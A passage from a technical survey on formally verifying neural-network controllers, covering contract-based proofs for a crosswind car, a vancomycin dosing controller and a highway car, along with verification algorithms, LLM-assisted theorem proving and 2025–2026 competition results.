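A simulator that uses coarse time steps can report crashes that could not happen. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops after exactly 10 metres. A simple simulator moves the car at its current speed for one time step and then reduces the speed. With 10 steps per second, the simulated car stops after 10.5 metres, and with 100 steps per second after 10.05. If there is a wall 10.2 metres away, only the coarser simulation reports a crash. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, most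 of the crashes caused by the network itself remained, so coarse steps do not explain them.

The closed-loop competition has no common standard for reporting a violation. The CORA and JuliaReach teams first enclose the violating run in guaranteed error bounds, because an ordinary simulation is not sound. CROWN-Reach reports some violations from simulation alone. A challenge should require the bounds, or at least require that the violation exceed the simulation error.

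A challenge also needs a rule for reporting proofs that cover only part of the starting set. The results table lists CORA's proof for the pole on a cart, which covers a reduced starting set, as verified with an asterisk. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property from a starting set with 1% of the original range in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume, and its table entry is "unknown". Reporting such results as "unknown" is the better choice. A challenge could also publish several nested starting sets as official instances, so that partial results can be compared.

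Participants may even submit different kinds of evidence. *On the road again safely* (2025) responded to the ABZ challenge with statistical model checking, which estimates from many simulated runs how well a property holds. Such estimates are useful, but unlike a proof, they do not establish that the property holds in every run of the model. Hoare and Misra wanted every claim of correctness to come with a plain statement of the proof's assumptions and limits, and of what it contributes to the dependability of the system. Such a statement is even more important for a challenge that accepts several kinds of evidence than it was for their repository of programs.

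### Graded instances and Hoare's criteria

A good series of instances changes one thing at a time. The navigation problem has two networks of the same size for the same task, one trained in the standard way and one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the state. CORA takes 412 seconds for the standard network and about 2 seconds for the other, so the training method affects how easy a network is to verify. The double-pendulum problem changes both the controller and the property, so its results don't show which controller is better. The tools find a violation for the controller labelled "more robust", and two of them prove the "less robust" one safe, but the "more robust" one must stay within tighter limits.

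Hoare, in *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), listed seventeen criteria for a grand challenge. They fall roughly into four groups:

- The importance of the goal: fundamental, astonishing, revolutionary, inspiring, understandable to the public, and historical, in the sense that people formulated it long ago.
- The organisation of the work: research-directed, international, cooperative, effective in changing what researchers do, and risk-managed.
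- The prospects: challenging, feasible because researchers now understand why earlier attempts failed, and useful even if the project as a whole fails.
- The means of judging it: testable by a clear measure at any time, incremental, with identified intermediate goals, and competitive, with clear criteria for who is winning.

Only the last group overlaps much with the checklist. Hoare's criteria help a community decide whether a goal is worth years of work, whereas the checklist helps an assessor decide whether a particular proof achieves it. Hoare's criterion of usefulness applies to the research, so it would not exclude a controller that does nothing. The criteria also don't mention physical equations or timing, because the verifying compiler was meant for ordinary programs. Hoare did foresee one of the difficulties, and warned that many proofs would fail only because somebody had omitted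 a fairly obvious precondition.

Hoare did not expect any challenge to meet all seventeen criteria. Leaving out a checklist item is more serious, because a single omission can reverse the answer, as in the pendulum example.

### Realism against tractability

Researchers disagree about how closely a challenge should resemble a real system. A central principle of the Verified Software Repository was that researchers should test tools against real systems. Hoare and Misra considered a program realistic if people had used it or an earlier version of it. The closed-loop competition does badly by that standard. Its networks have at most about a thousand neurons, its pendulum swings under a gravity of 1, and its aeroplane has a mass of 1.

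Simple problems make useful challenges because existing tools fail even on these. No tool has solved the docking problem as published, although its equations are linear and its network has only two hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. Balancing the pole on the cart is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and over-approximation errors can accumulate over those 500 decisions. If the organisers added a camera and a large vision network to either problem, every tool would probably fail, and nobody would learn which part caused the failure.

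A more basic objection is that realistic components may have no specification to be verified against. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, call the formal verification of ML components a "somewhat ill-posed problem" because the algorithms are complex, the input spaces are enormous, and there is no agreement on what it means for such a component to be correct. Only the last reason makes the problem ill-posed, and it applies to image classifiers rather than to networks like the one in the crosswind example.

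Dreossi and colleagues follow the Verified AI proposal and state the property for the whole system: a car with automatic emergency braking must always stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle. They keep a realistic vision network, but they do not expect to prove a system correct with models of this kind, which may contain components that nobody can inspect. Their method only searches for counterexamples.

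Small problems are better for comparing proof methods, provided that their designers add realistic features one at a time, while realistic systems are better for finding faults. A challenge with both aims should include separate instances for each, because a search that finds no crashes in a realistic simulator supports a very different claim from a proof about a small model.

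## Deriving the network's requirement from a proof about the whole system

The network in the crosswind example must keep its output within 1.25 of −2x₀ + x₁. This bound comes from a proof that the car stays on the road with any controller that meets it, so a particular network only needs to be checked against the bound.

Daggitt and colleagues put the method in general form. Let Φ be the safety property of the whole system and ψ a condition on the controller. Someone then has to prove two statements:

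- ψ(N), meaning that the network N satisfies the condition.
- For every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))), meaning that the system is safe with any controller that satisfies the condition.

People can prove the statement about every f with ordinary mathematics in a theorem prover, because it does not involve the network's weights. A network solver can check the statement about the network N, since the plant does not appear in it. After retraining the network, engineers only have to repeat the solver's check.

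### Where the bound of 1.25 comes from

At each step the car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind, and the software then adds the network's output to the velocity. Suppose the output is −2x₀ + x₁ + δ, where δ is the network's deviation from the ideal. Substituting this into the equations of motion makes the old position and velocity cancel, which leaves

next position = change in wind − 2 × (error in x₀) + (error in x₁) + δ

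The wind changes by at most 1 and each sensor error is at most 0.25, so everything except δ adds up to at most 1.75. The road extends 3 units to each side of the centre line, so the car stays on the road if δ is smaller than 1.25.

The network only has to meet the bound when both readings are within 3.25, and a car within 3 units of the centre line always produces such readings. The argument therefore applies at every later step. A proper induction needs an invariant stating that the position is within 3 and that the sum of position, velocity and wind is strictly between −2 and 2. Position alone would not be enough, since a car near the centre could be moving sideways fast.

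The condition on the network is a *contract*, which specifies what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Here the assumption is that the readings are within 3.25, and the guarantee is the bound on the output. The permitted outputs form a *control envelope*, the set of all actions proved safe in each state. This envelope is a band 2.5 units wide, and developers can train the network to follow any behaviour inside it, such as the smoothest.

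Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that putting the network itself into the formal model usually makes a proof that covers unlimited time infeasible, so the envelope has to stand in for the network. An envelope is short enough for a theorem prover to handle, and checking the network becomes a separate step.

### The vancomycin controller

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys. *Vancomycert* presents a controller that chooses a dose every 12 hours. Its network receives the drug concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit, C_safe.

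The plant model treats the body as one well-mixed volume. A single dose D produces the following concentration after t hours:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the blood absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which the body eliminates it, and V is the volume. The concentration rises at first and then falls. Its derivative is zero at the peak, which comes at

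t_peak = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

Now suppose that the blood already contains a concentration c when the controller f chooses the next dose. The dose is safe if its own peak fits into the room that is left. This gives the condition ψ, which must hold for every c from 0 to C_safe:

c + C(f(c), t_peak) ≤ C_safe

The exponentials depend only on the patient's constants, so they are fixed numbers before the condition reaches a solver. The condition is then linear in c and in the dose, and most network solvers can handle only linear conditions.

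For example, suppose the absorption rate is 1 per hour, the elimination rate 0.1 per hour, the volume 50 litres, the limit 20 mg/L and the current level 8 mg/L. The peak comes after ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.56 hours. At that time the two exponentials are 0.774 and 0.077, so each milligram adds about 0.0155 mg/L. The current level is 12 mg/L below the limit, so the network may give up to about 775 mg.

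*Vancomycert* proves by induction over the number of doses that ψ is enough. The proof is written in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. For the first dose, ψ gives the result directly. For a later dose, the proof assumes that the total has stayed within the limit until the controller gives that dose. At that moment the total has some value c, which is below the limit, so ψ applies. The theorem requires the interval between doses to be at least t_peak, so every earlier dose is already past its peak and their combined contribution can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total never exceeds c plus that peak, which ψ keeps within the limit. The proof therefore covers treatment of any length.

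The condition is stricter than the model requires, because it ignores how far the existing drug level falls while the patient absorbs the new dose. If the patient has fully absorbed the earlier doses, 775 mg produces an actual peak of only about 18.3 mg/L, and it would take about 880 mg to reach 20 mg/L. A network that proposed 850 mg would fail the check even though that dose would not harm the modelled patient. Conditions derived this way often reject some safe controllers, because they are kept simple to make them easier to prove sufficient and easier to check.

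### What the vancomycin proof establishes

The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. Daggitt and colleagues report that the solver Marabou verified ψ and that the Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. The proof holds for all positive constants as long as kₐ and kₑ differ, but Marabou's result covers only the constants in the query, so a patient with different constants needs a new run. Neither publication gives Marabou's running time.

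The property that Marabou checked differs slightly from ψ, because the solver cannot handle the strict inequalities that appear when it negates ψ to look for a counterexample. *Vancomycert* therefore splits the condition at 99% of the limit. Up to that point, the network must satisfy a strict version of ψ. Above it, the network's output must be smaller than a tiny amount ε, which the proof treats as zero. The network's output is always slightly positive, and any positive dose at the limit is too much, so the theorem describes the device only if its software rounds these outputs down to zero.

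A bigger problem is that the theorem defines the total concentration as the sum of the controller's own doses. The patient's initial level influences the first dose but is left out of the sum. For someone who starts at 8 mg/L and receives 775 mg, the sum after 12 hours is 5.2 mg/L, but the true level is 7.6 mg/L. A controller that relied on the sum could give 957 mg next, raising the true level to about 20.8 mg/L. A device that measures the blood before each dose would give at most about 801 mg. The proof looks easy to repair, since the initial level only decays and fits into the same induction, but the published theorem does not cover patients who start with the drug in their blood.

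The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but for severe infections hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. With the same illustrative values, 775 mg infused over one hour would bring the level to about 22 mg/L, above the limit, since the drug enters the blood faster than the model assumes. The method would still work with an equation for infusions, in which the level peaks at the end of the infusion, but someone would have to derive a new ψ and check the network again.

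The constants are another weak point. If the kidneys eliminate the drug at half the assumed rate, ψ permits only about 700 mg. Kidney function can change during treatment, and vancomycin itself may cause the change. A clinical version would have to make ψ hold for a range of constants or estimate the constants repeatedly. Adding up the doses, which both publications describe as an over-approximation, is exact in this linear model.

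The proof does not require the treatment to be effective, so a controller that gave almost no drug would pass. *Vancomycert* does not evaluate how well the trained network treats patients. Its purpose was to show that the proof and the network check can fit together, and they do, except for the initial level.

### The highway car and its safe distance

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to the ABZ 2025 motorway challenge, where the network's requirement is nonlinear. They used *differential dynamic logic*, or dL, a logic for programs that can contain differential equations. A dL program can assign a value to a variable, pick an arbitrary value, test a condition, let the plant evolve along its equations, or repeat a block any number of times. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. A typical safety theorem has the form

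initial conditions → [(control; plant)*] no collision

The star stands for any number of repetitions, so the theorem has no time limit. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, checks the proof.

The model contains two cars in one lane. The other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The controlled car decides at least once every T seconds, but not on a fixed schedule, so the result, unlike the pendulum's, does not depend on exact timing. Neither car drives backwards or exceeds the speed limit. The controlled car can always decelerate at b or more, and the car in front may decelerate at up to B.

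Suppose the controlled car is behind, at speed v, and considers an acceleration a for the next T seconds. The car in front has speed v_f, and both cars have length L. If a is no harder than braking at b and the car would still be moving after T seconds, the choice is safe when

distance > L + v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B) + (1 + a/b) × (aT²/2 + vT)

The distance is measured between the same point on each car, so it must include one car length. The squared terms are the two braking distances. The last term covers the distance travelled before the next decision and the change in braking distance caused by the new speed.

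Take both cars at 30 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², a reaction time of one second and a length of 5 metres. Each car needs 90 metres to brake, so those terms cancel. If the controlled car accelerates at 2 m/s² for a second, it covers 31 metres and reaches 32 m/s, from which it needs another 102.4 metres to stop. It uses 43.4 metres more than the car in front, and adding the car length gives 48.4. Other choices need less:

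| Choice for the next second | Distance must exceed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 48.4 m |
| Hold speed | 35 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 22.4 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 5 m |

These rows are a slice of the control envelope. At 40 metres, the car may hold its speed or brake, but it may not accelerate at 2 m/s². The result is sensitive to the assumption about brakes. If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the controlled car is still guaranteed only 5 m/s², the distance required to hold speed rises from 35 to almost 69 metres.

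The invariant is the same condition, except that it counts only the time left until the next decision. Prebet and colleagues used it to prove that the cars never collide, whether the controlled car is behind or ahead. KeYmaera X checks all eight proofs, including those that connect the model to the network, in about three minutes. The model has only one other car, so the theorem does not cover a car between two others. It also does not cover lane changes.

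### From the envelope to a question about the network

A control envelope in dL is a program with free choices, which a network solver cannot read. *ModelPlex* turns it into a formula of plain arithmetic that relates the values before a decision to the values after it. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car that sets its own velocity v directly and must keep its position p positive. If it decides at least every T seconds, the formula is essentially

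p + T·v⁺ > 0

where v⁺ is the newly chosen velocity. With p = 3 and T = 1, a velocity of −2 passes and −4 fails. Because ModelPlex derives the formula by proof, any decision that satisfies it is one that the safety theorem covers. Software can evaluate such a formula during operation, as a runtime monitor.

*VerSAILLE* uses the formula before deployment instead. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove that it is enough to check one statement for every input of the network:

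invariant → ModelPlex formula

If a sound solver finds no input that satisfies the invariant and violates the formula, the closed loop with this network is safe for unlimited time. The invariant matters because it excludes states that the system never reaches from the check. In the toy example, the network may output anything when p is already negative.

To make the theorem precise, they describe the network as a dL program with exactly the same inputs and outputs, and show that the envelope allows every action of this program. The program is only there to give "replace the envelope with the network" an exact meaning, and nobody has to reason about it by hand.

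The highway network outputs three scores, for braking, holding speed and accelerating, rather than an acceleration, and conventional software carries out the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues therefore add this step to the model and prove that the safety theorem still holds. They also list their assumptions about the software, such as that it applies the right acceleration and resets the decision timer. The theorem does not apply if the real software violates these assumptions, as the simulator supplied with the challenge did.

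The safe-distance condition contains squared speeds and has many cases. Ordinary network solvers accept neither feature, so Teuber and colleagues built *NCubeV*. It first replaces each curved boundary with conservative straight pieces and divides the problem into linear queries for an existing solver. Such a query may produce a false alarm near a curve. But a ReLU network is linear in a small region around any given input, so NCubeV can check the exact condition there with only the network's inputs as unknowns. This makes the method complete as well as sound.

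For a set of networks that produce climb and descend advisories for pilots, Teuber and colleagues count up to 39 trillion possible queries with a straightforward expansion and about 19,000 with their own method. There are eight networks, one for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLU units. The envelope and its safety proof come from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues on aircraft collision avoidance. For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, NCubeV proved two of the networks safe, each in about 20 minutes. One of these proofs needed the exact check, because the linear approximation alone had raised false alarms. For the other six networks, NCubeV took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list all the regions with unsafe advice. In one of those cases, the network's advice to a climbing pilot is to descend, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

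### What NCubeV found in the highway networks

Neither highway network passed. After the first one failed, Prebet and colleagues trained a second to handle emergencies better. In each control round of training, the car in front had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the training runs began in states where the car could still avoid a crash. They also made the second network much smaller, because analysis time can grow exponentially with network size. The layer sizes of the first network come from their conference slides.

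| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 × 256 units | 2 × 16 units |
| Cars in the analysis | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Analysis time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes, car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

NCubeV returns regions of inputs in which the network chooses an action outside the envelope, with one representative input for each region. Prebet and colleagues started the simulator from these representatives and counted the runs that ended in a crash. Because every run starts from a state in which the network makes a bad decision, the counts do not measure crash rates in ordinary driving. Some bad decisions do not lead to a crash, since the car in front seldom brakes hard in default traffic and the car behind may follow too closely without hitting it.

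For the same reason, the table doesn't show that the second network is nine times as dangerous as the first. The number of regions depends on how the solver and the network's units divide the input space, and a region can be large or tiny. The analysis of the second network also included traffic with up to five cars and assumed that all cars brake equally hard. A fair comparison would start both networks from the same random sample of states.

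The results show that ordinary testing had missed real faults. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated trips behind a car that braked hard, but it crashed thousands of times when started from the solver's states. The simulator's coarse time steps explain only a small share of these crashes. Braking would have prevented all 538 of the first network's crashes.

For the larger traffic scenes, Prebet and colleagues also assumed that each of the cars further ahead is faster than the one behind it. A successful proof would have held only under that assumption, which real queues constantly violate.

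### What the method needs

The method depends first on a trusted plant model. The highway theorem holds for every choice the other driver makes, but only if the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration. The vancomycin theorem holds only if its equations fit the patient. The oral model shows how a valid proof can permit an overdose in practice. Mitsch suggests using ModelPlex to check the plant as well, by comparing measurements with the model during operation.

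Someone also has to find the invariant and the condition on the network, and there is no general method for this. In the car and drug examples, the idea was to check that an emergency action, such as braking hard or giving no more of the drug, would still work after the next decision. For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues could reuse a published result. The condition must also be simple enough for a solver to handle. It has to refer to quantities that the network receives, which is a problem when the input is a camera image.

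The method also needs a network that meets the derived requirement. Teuber and colleagues say the bottleneck for further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time, and six of their eight aircraft networks and both highway networks support this claim. Mitsch proposes using the envelope in training, rewarding the network for keeping a margin from the boundary. Designers can also choose a less restrictive envelope.

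The last requirement is the labour of writing the proofs. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) illustrate the traditional workload in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* with the verified C compiler CompCert, which needed roughly 100,000 lines of Rocq proof for 42,000 lines of code. *Vancomycert* lists the time its approach takes as a limitation that would probably put off industrial users with no safety-critical property to verify.

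### What AI changes about the labour

By late 2026 this took much less effort. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and tests it on five problems that the prover's own automation could not solve, including a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the coolant system of a nuclear power plant. The model analyses the problem and proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and reports where it fails, and the model summarises the findings before trying again. A wrong script wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because KeYmaera X checks every step.

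GPT-5 proved all five. The coolant problem had taken a human expert three days, while the successful batch of runs took 47 minutes and cost about 7 dollars. When the model received the full history of its attempts instead of summaries, it solved only two of the five.

Kabra and colleagues also removed some of the assumptions and asked the model for a control envelope. The model proposed conditions for loops and differential equations, where no routine calculation works, and the provers tested each proposal. This succeeded for four of the five problems within a budget of ten dollars per problem. It is the more important result for networks, because VerSAILLE needs the envelope as its input, and until recently a person usually had to find it. None of the five problems contained a network, though, so nobody yet knows how often an envelope found this way is permissive enough for a trained controller.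 GPT-5 is well behind the current models, so these success rates probably understate what is now possible.

The same change has happened with general proof assistants. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), AI agents turned a proof written by a person into 1,938 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle for $139. At that rate, a proof as long as the vancomycin one would cost less than $100, although proofs about differential equations may be harder. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a far larger job, verifying the small operating system xv6 in Rocq. Claude ran for 2,153 hours on subscriptions that cost less than $3,000. The two authors sent 6,058 prompts, so the work still needed a lot of human direction.

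The remaining human work is mostly getting the definitions and theorem statements right. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), an account of how AI agents moved CompCert from Rocq to the proof assistant Lean in six weeks, warns that Lean can accept a correct proof of a wrongly translated theorem. The reviewers in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* spent their time comparing definitions and theorem statements with the original paper, since Isabelle had already checked the proofs. The vancomycin theorem shows why definitions need this scrutiny. Rocq accepted its proof, but a reader finds the missing initial level only by looking up how the theorem defines "total concentration".

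## Checking the network against its requirement

Once someone has derived the input condition P and the output condition Q, a solver can automatically check whether P implies Q by searching for a counterexample. If solvers find one, most print "sat", short for satisfiable, and return the input. If they can show that none exists, they print "unsat", which means that P implies Q.

### A network with two units

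This network is small enough to check by hand with each of the main methods:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Let P be the condition that x lies between −1 and 1, and Q the condition that y ≤ 0.6. The output is 0 for negative x, equals x from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 0.5 after that. It never exceeds 0.5, so the requirement holds with a margin of 0.1. A network with hundreds of inputs can't be plotted, so a solver has to establish this from the weights.

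### Constraint solving

Reluplex (2017) and its successor Marabou treat the network as a set of constraints. If p and q are the outputs of the two units, a violation means p − q > 0.6. The solver adds this as a constraint and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, handles the linear constraints quickly. The ReLUs are not linear, so in a simplified version of the method the solver first replaces each with weaker linear conditions. For the first unit, p must be at least 0, at least x, and at most (x + 1)/2, which is the line joining the unit's values at the two ends of its input range.

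Simplex might now return x = 0.5, p = 0.75 and q = 0. These values satisfy the linear conditions, but in the real network p would be 0.5. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x ≤ 0, then p = 0 and y cannot be positive. If x ≥ 0, then p = x, and since q is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5, y cannot exceed 0.5. Neither case contains a violation, so the network meets the requirement.

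The solver never had to split on the second unit. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes this approach in Marabou as lazy search, combined with deductions that simplify units before any splitting. For example, if the bounds show that a unit's input is always negative, the solver can replace the unit with zero.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each ReLU gets a variable z that is either 0 or 1. For the first unit the constraints are:

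p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ z, p ≤ x + 1 − z

The constraints force p = x if z = 1 and p = 0 if z = 0. With similar constraints for q, an optimiser finds that the largest possible value of p − q is exactly 0.5.

Such optimisers first let z take fractional values. The last two constraints then add up to 2p ≤ x + 1, which is the same sloping line as before and gives a first bound of 0.75. The optimiser then branches on z, much as Marabou splits on a unit, and reaches 0.5. The constants in the constraints come from the range of the unit's input, so narrower ranges make the search faster.

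### Interval and linear bounds

The method that needs the least computation is the interval calculation from the earlier toy network. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which doesn't prove the requirement. Intervals are a simple case of abstract interpretation, a general theory of sound approximation. Urban and Miné (2021) trace the theory to the late 1970s in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*.

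Intervals ignore the fact that both units receive the same x. CROWN, the method behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN, keeps track of x by bounding each unit with straight lines. If a unit's input s ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The calculation starts at the output and works back to the input. An upper bound on y needs the upper line for the first unit and, because of the minus sign, the lower line for the second:

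y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5α + (0.5 − α)x

With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is 1.5. The best choice is α = 0.5, where x cancels and the bound is 0.75. In large networks, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of thousands of units by gradient ascent.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that one such pass takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation in training. In a deeper network, the tool must also find the input range of each hidden unit, and it can do this by running the same kind of pass on the layers before that unit.

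### Branch and bound

Even the best single relaxation leaves the requirement undecided, since 0.75 is more than 0.6. Branch and bound divides the problem and computes new bounds for each part. For x from −1 to 0, both units are zero and so is y. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit equals x exactly, so only the second needs a relaxation:

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

With α = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x, so two pieces are enough to prove the requirement. Interval bounds would need ten pieces if the tool kept halving every undecided piece, because they overestimate y by the width of the piece on the flat part of the curve.

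Splitting at x = 0 divides the input range and also settles the first unit. In larger networks, splitting on inputs and splitting on units are different strategies. Splitting on inputs works well for controllers with a few inputs. For images with thousands of pixels, tools usually split on units instead. According to Li and colleagues, when α,β-CROWN splits on inputs, it often chooses the one with the largest product of range width and coefficient in the linear bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

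Before starting this search, the tool looks for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds, and it branches only if that pass is inconclusive.

### Completeness and NP-completeness

| Method | Result for the example | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one pass | y ≤ 1, undecided | No |
| Linear bounds, one pass | y ≤ 0.75, undecided | No |
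| Constraint solving | No violation exists | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | Maximum is 0.5 | Yes |
| Linear bounds with branching on units | y ≤ 0.5, proved | Yes, if it solves the final linear cases exactly |

Urban and Miné point out that no automatic tool can decide correctness for every conventional program. But an ordinary ReLU network has no loops and a fixed number of units, so a complete method can in principle check every case.

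Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for two reasons. Given the correct case for every unit, the network becomes linear, and a computer can find the violation quickly. The problem is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, because every 3-SAT problem can be encoded as a ReLU network. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Take the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network that subtracts all these units from 1 outputs 1 only if every clause is true. Two more units per variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1, which represent neither true nor false.

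This is a worst-case result. A unit whose input never changes sign needs no splitting, so a large network can be easy to verify if most of its units are stable in this sense. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### What the tools solved in 2025 and 2026

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN solved about 95% of the instances, NeuralSAT 90%, PyRAT 78% and CORA 69%, according to the result tables of Kaulen and colleagues. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of 3,373 instances, vibecheck 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. These averages flatter the tools, because almost a third of the 2026 instances concern two small text classifiers with 128 hidden units each. Ladner and colleagues report much more varied results for individual benchmarks:

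| 2026 benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu), 300 units | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Stability of a drone controller, 275 parameters | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| Vision transformers, 68,000–76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
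| Image networks trained for verifiability | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image network, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network, VGG-16, but only 62% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 instances allow a change to only one pixel, whereas the transformer instances allow a small change to every pixel. Transformers also contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound than ReLUs. For the traffic signs, no tool proved any property in either year, and every solved instance was solved by finding a counterexample.

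The time limits are short, at 100 seconds per instance for CIFAR-100 and the transformers, so a safety team with a week could expect to solve more instances. Progress is uneven. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 129 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026, with a new random choice of images, but on the transformers it went from 125 to 123.

Memory also limits verification. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* addresses this by dividing the verification of a network into a sequence of smaller problems. The tool computes an assumption for each sub-problem and refines it if it is too imprecise. On seven networks and 140 properties, this approach verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing tools. The assumptions only have to be strong enough for the proof, so they can be used even if no part of the network means anything to a person.

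König tested whether using more than one tool helps, running eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-processor time. On ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, five processor-based tools together solved 1,913 of 2,500 instances, but only 42 were solved by all five. The best tools often succeeded on different instances. The advantage of using several tools may have shrunk since, because in 2026 α,β-CROWN solved at least as many instances as any other tool on 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks. A second tool is still valuable for checking the first one's results.

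### Wrong answers

In the 2025 neural network verification competition, every instance of the SoundnessBench benchmark had a hidden counterexample. Two verifiers still reported some of the 50 properties as proved: CORA 18 and NeuralSAT 12. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition in two ways, awarding points for these false proofs when they checked counterexamples exactly and counting them as errors when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

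A similar conflict arose on CIFAR-100. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 instances had both a reported proof and a counterexample. NNV came first on this benchmark under exact scoring but last, with 19 errors, when the tolerance was applied. Its entry included a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

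SobolBox shows the danger of treating an unsuccessful search as a proof. It samples inputs, looks for extreme outputs near the best samples, and prints "unsat" if every output it has computed obeys the requirement. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, exact scoring accepted 1,122 of them, and scoring with the tolerance accepted 740.

The 2026 figures count wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples together. NeuralSAT had 94 in total, nnenum had 58, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none.

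A result can be doubtful even when no error has been recorded. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images with easily found counterexamples, which left little that could contradict ACT's results. ACT proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and had ten errors on other benchmarks. Its 200 transformer proofs need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

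### Training a network that is easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The running example has an equivalent form:

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

The inner unit lies between 0 and 1, so the outer unit and y both lie between 0 and 0.5. Plain intervals now give the exact maximum and prove the requirement without splitting. The competition benchmark ReluSplitter does the reverse, rewriting networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable units.

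Training can favour weights that make the network easy to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example. *Certified training* also computes bounds on the output for a whole region around the example, and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. Linear bounds can be used here too, because the training algorithm can calculate how they change with each weight. The benefit can be large for small controllers, as it was for the two networks in the closed-loop navigation problem.

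For images, the cost in accuracy is high. Kaulen contributed six such networks to the 2026 competition and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves that no allowed change alters the answer. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

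| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
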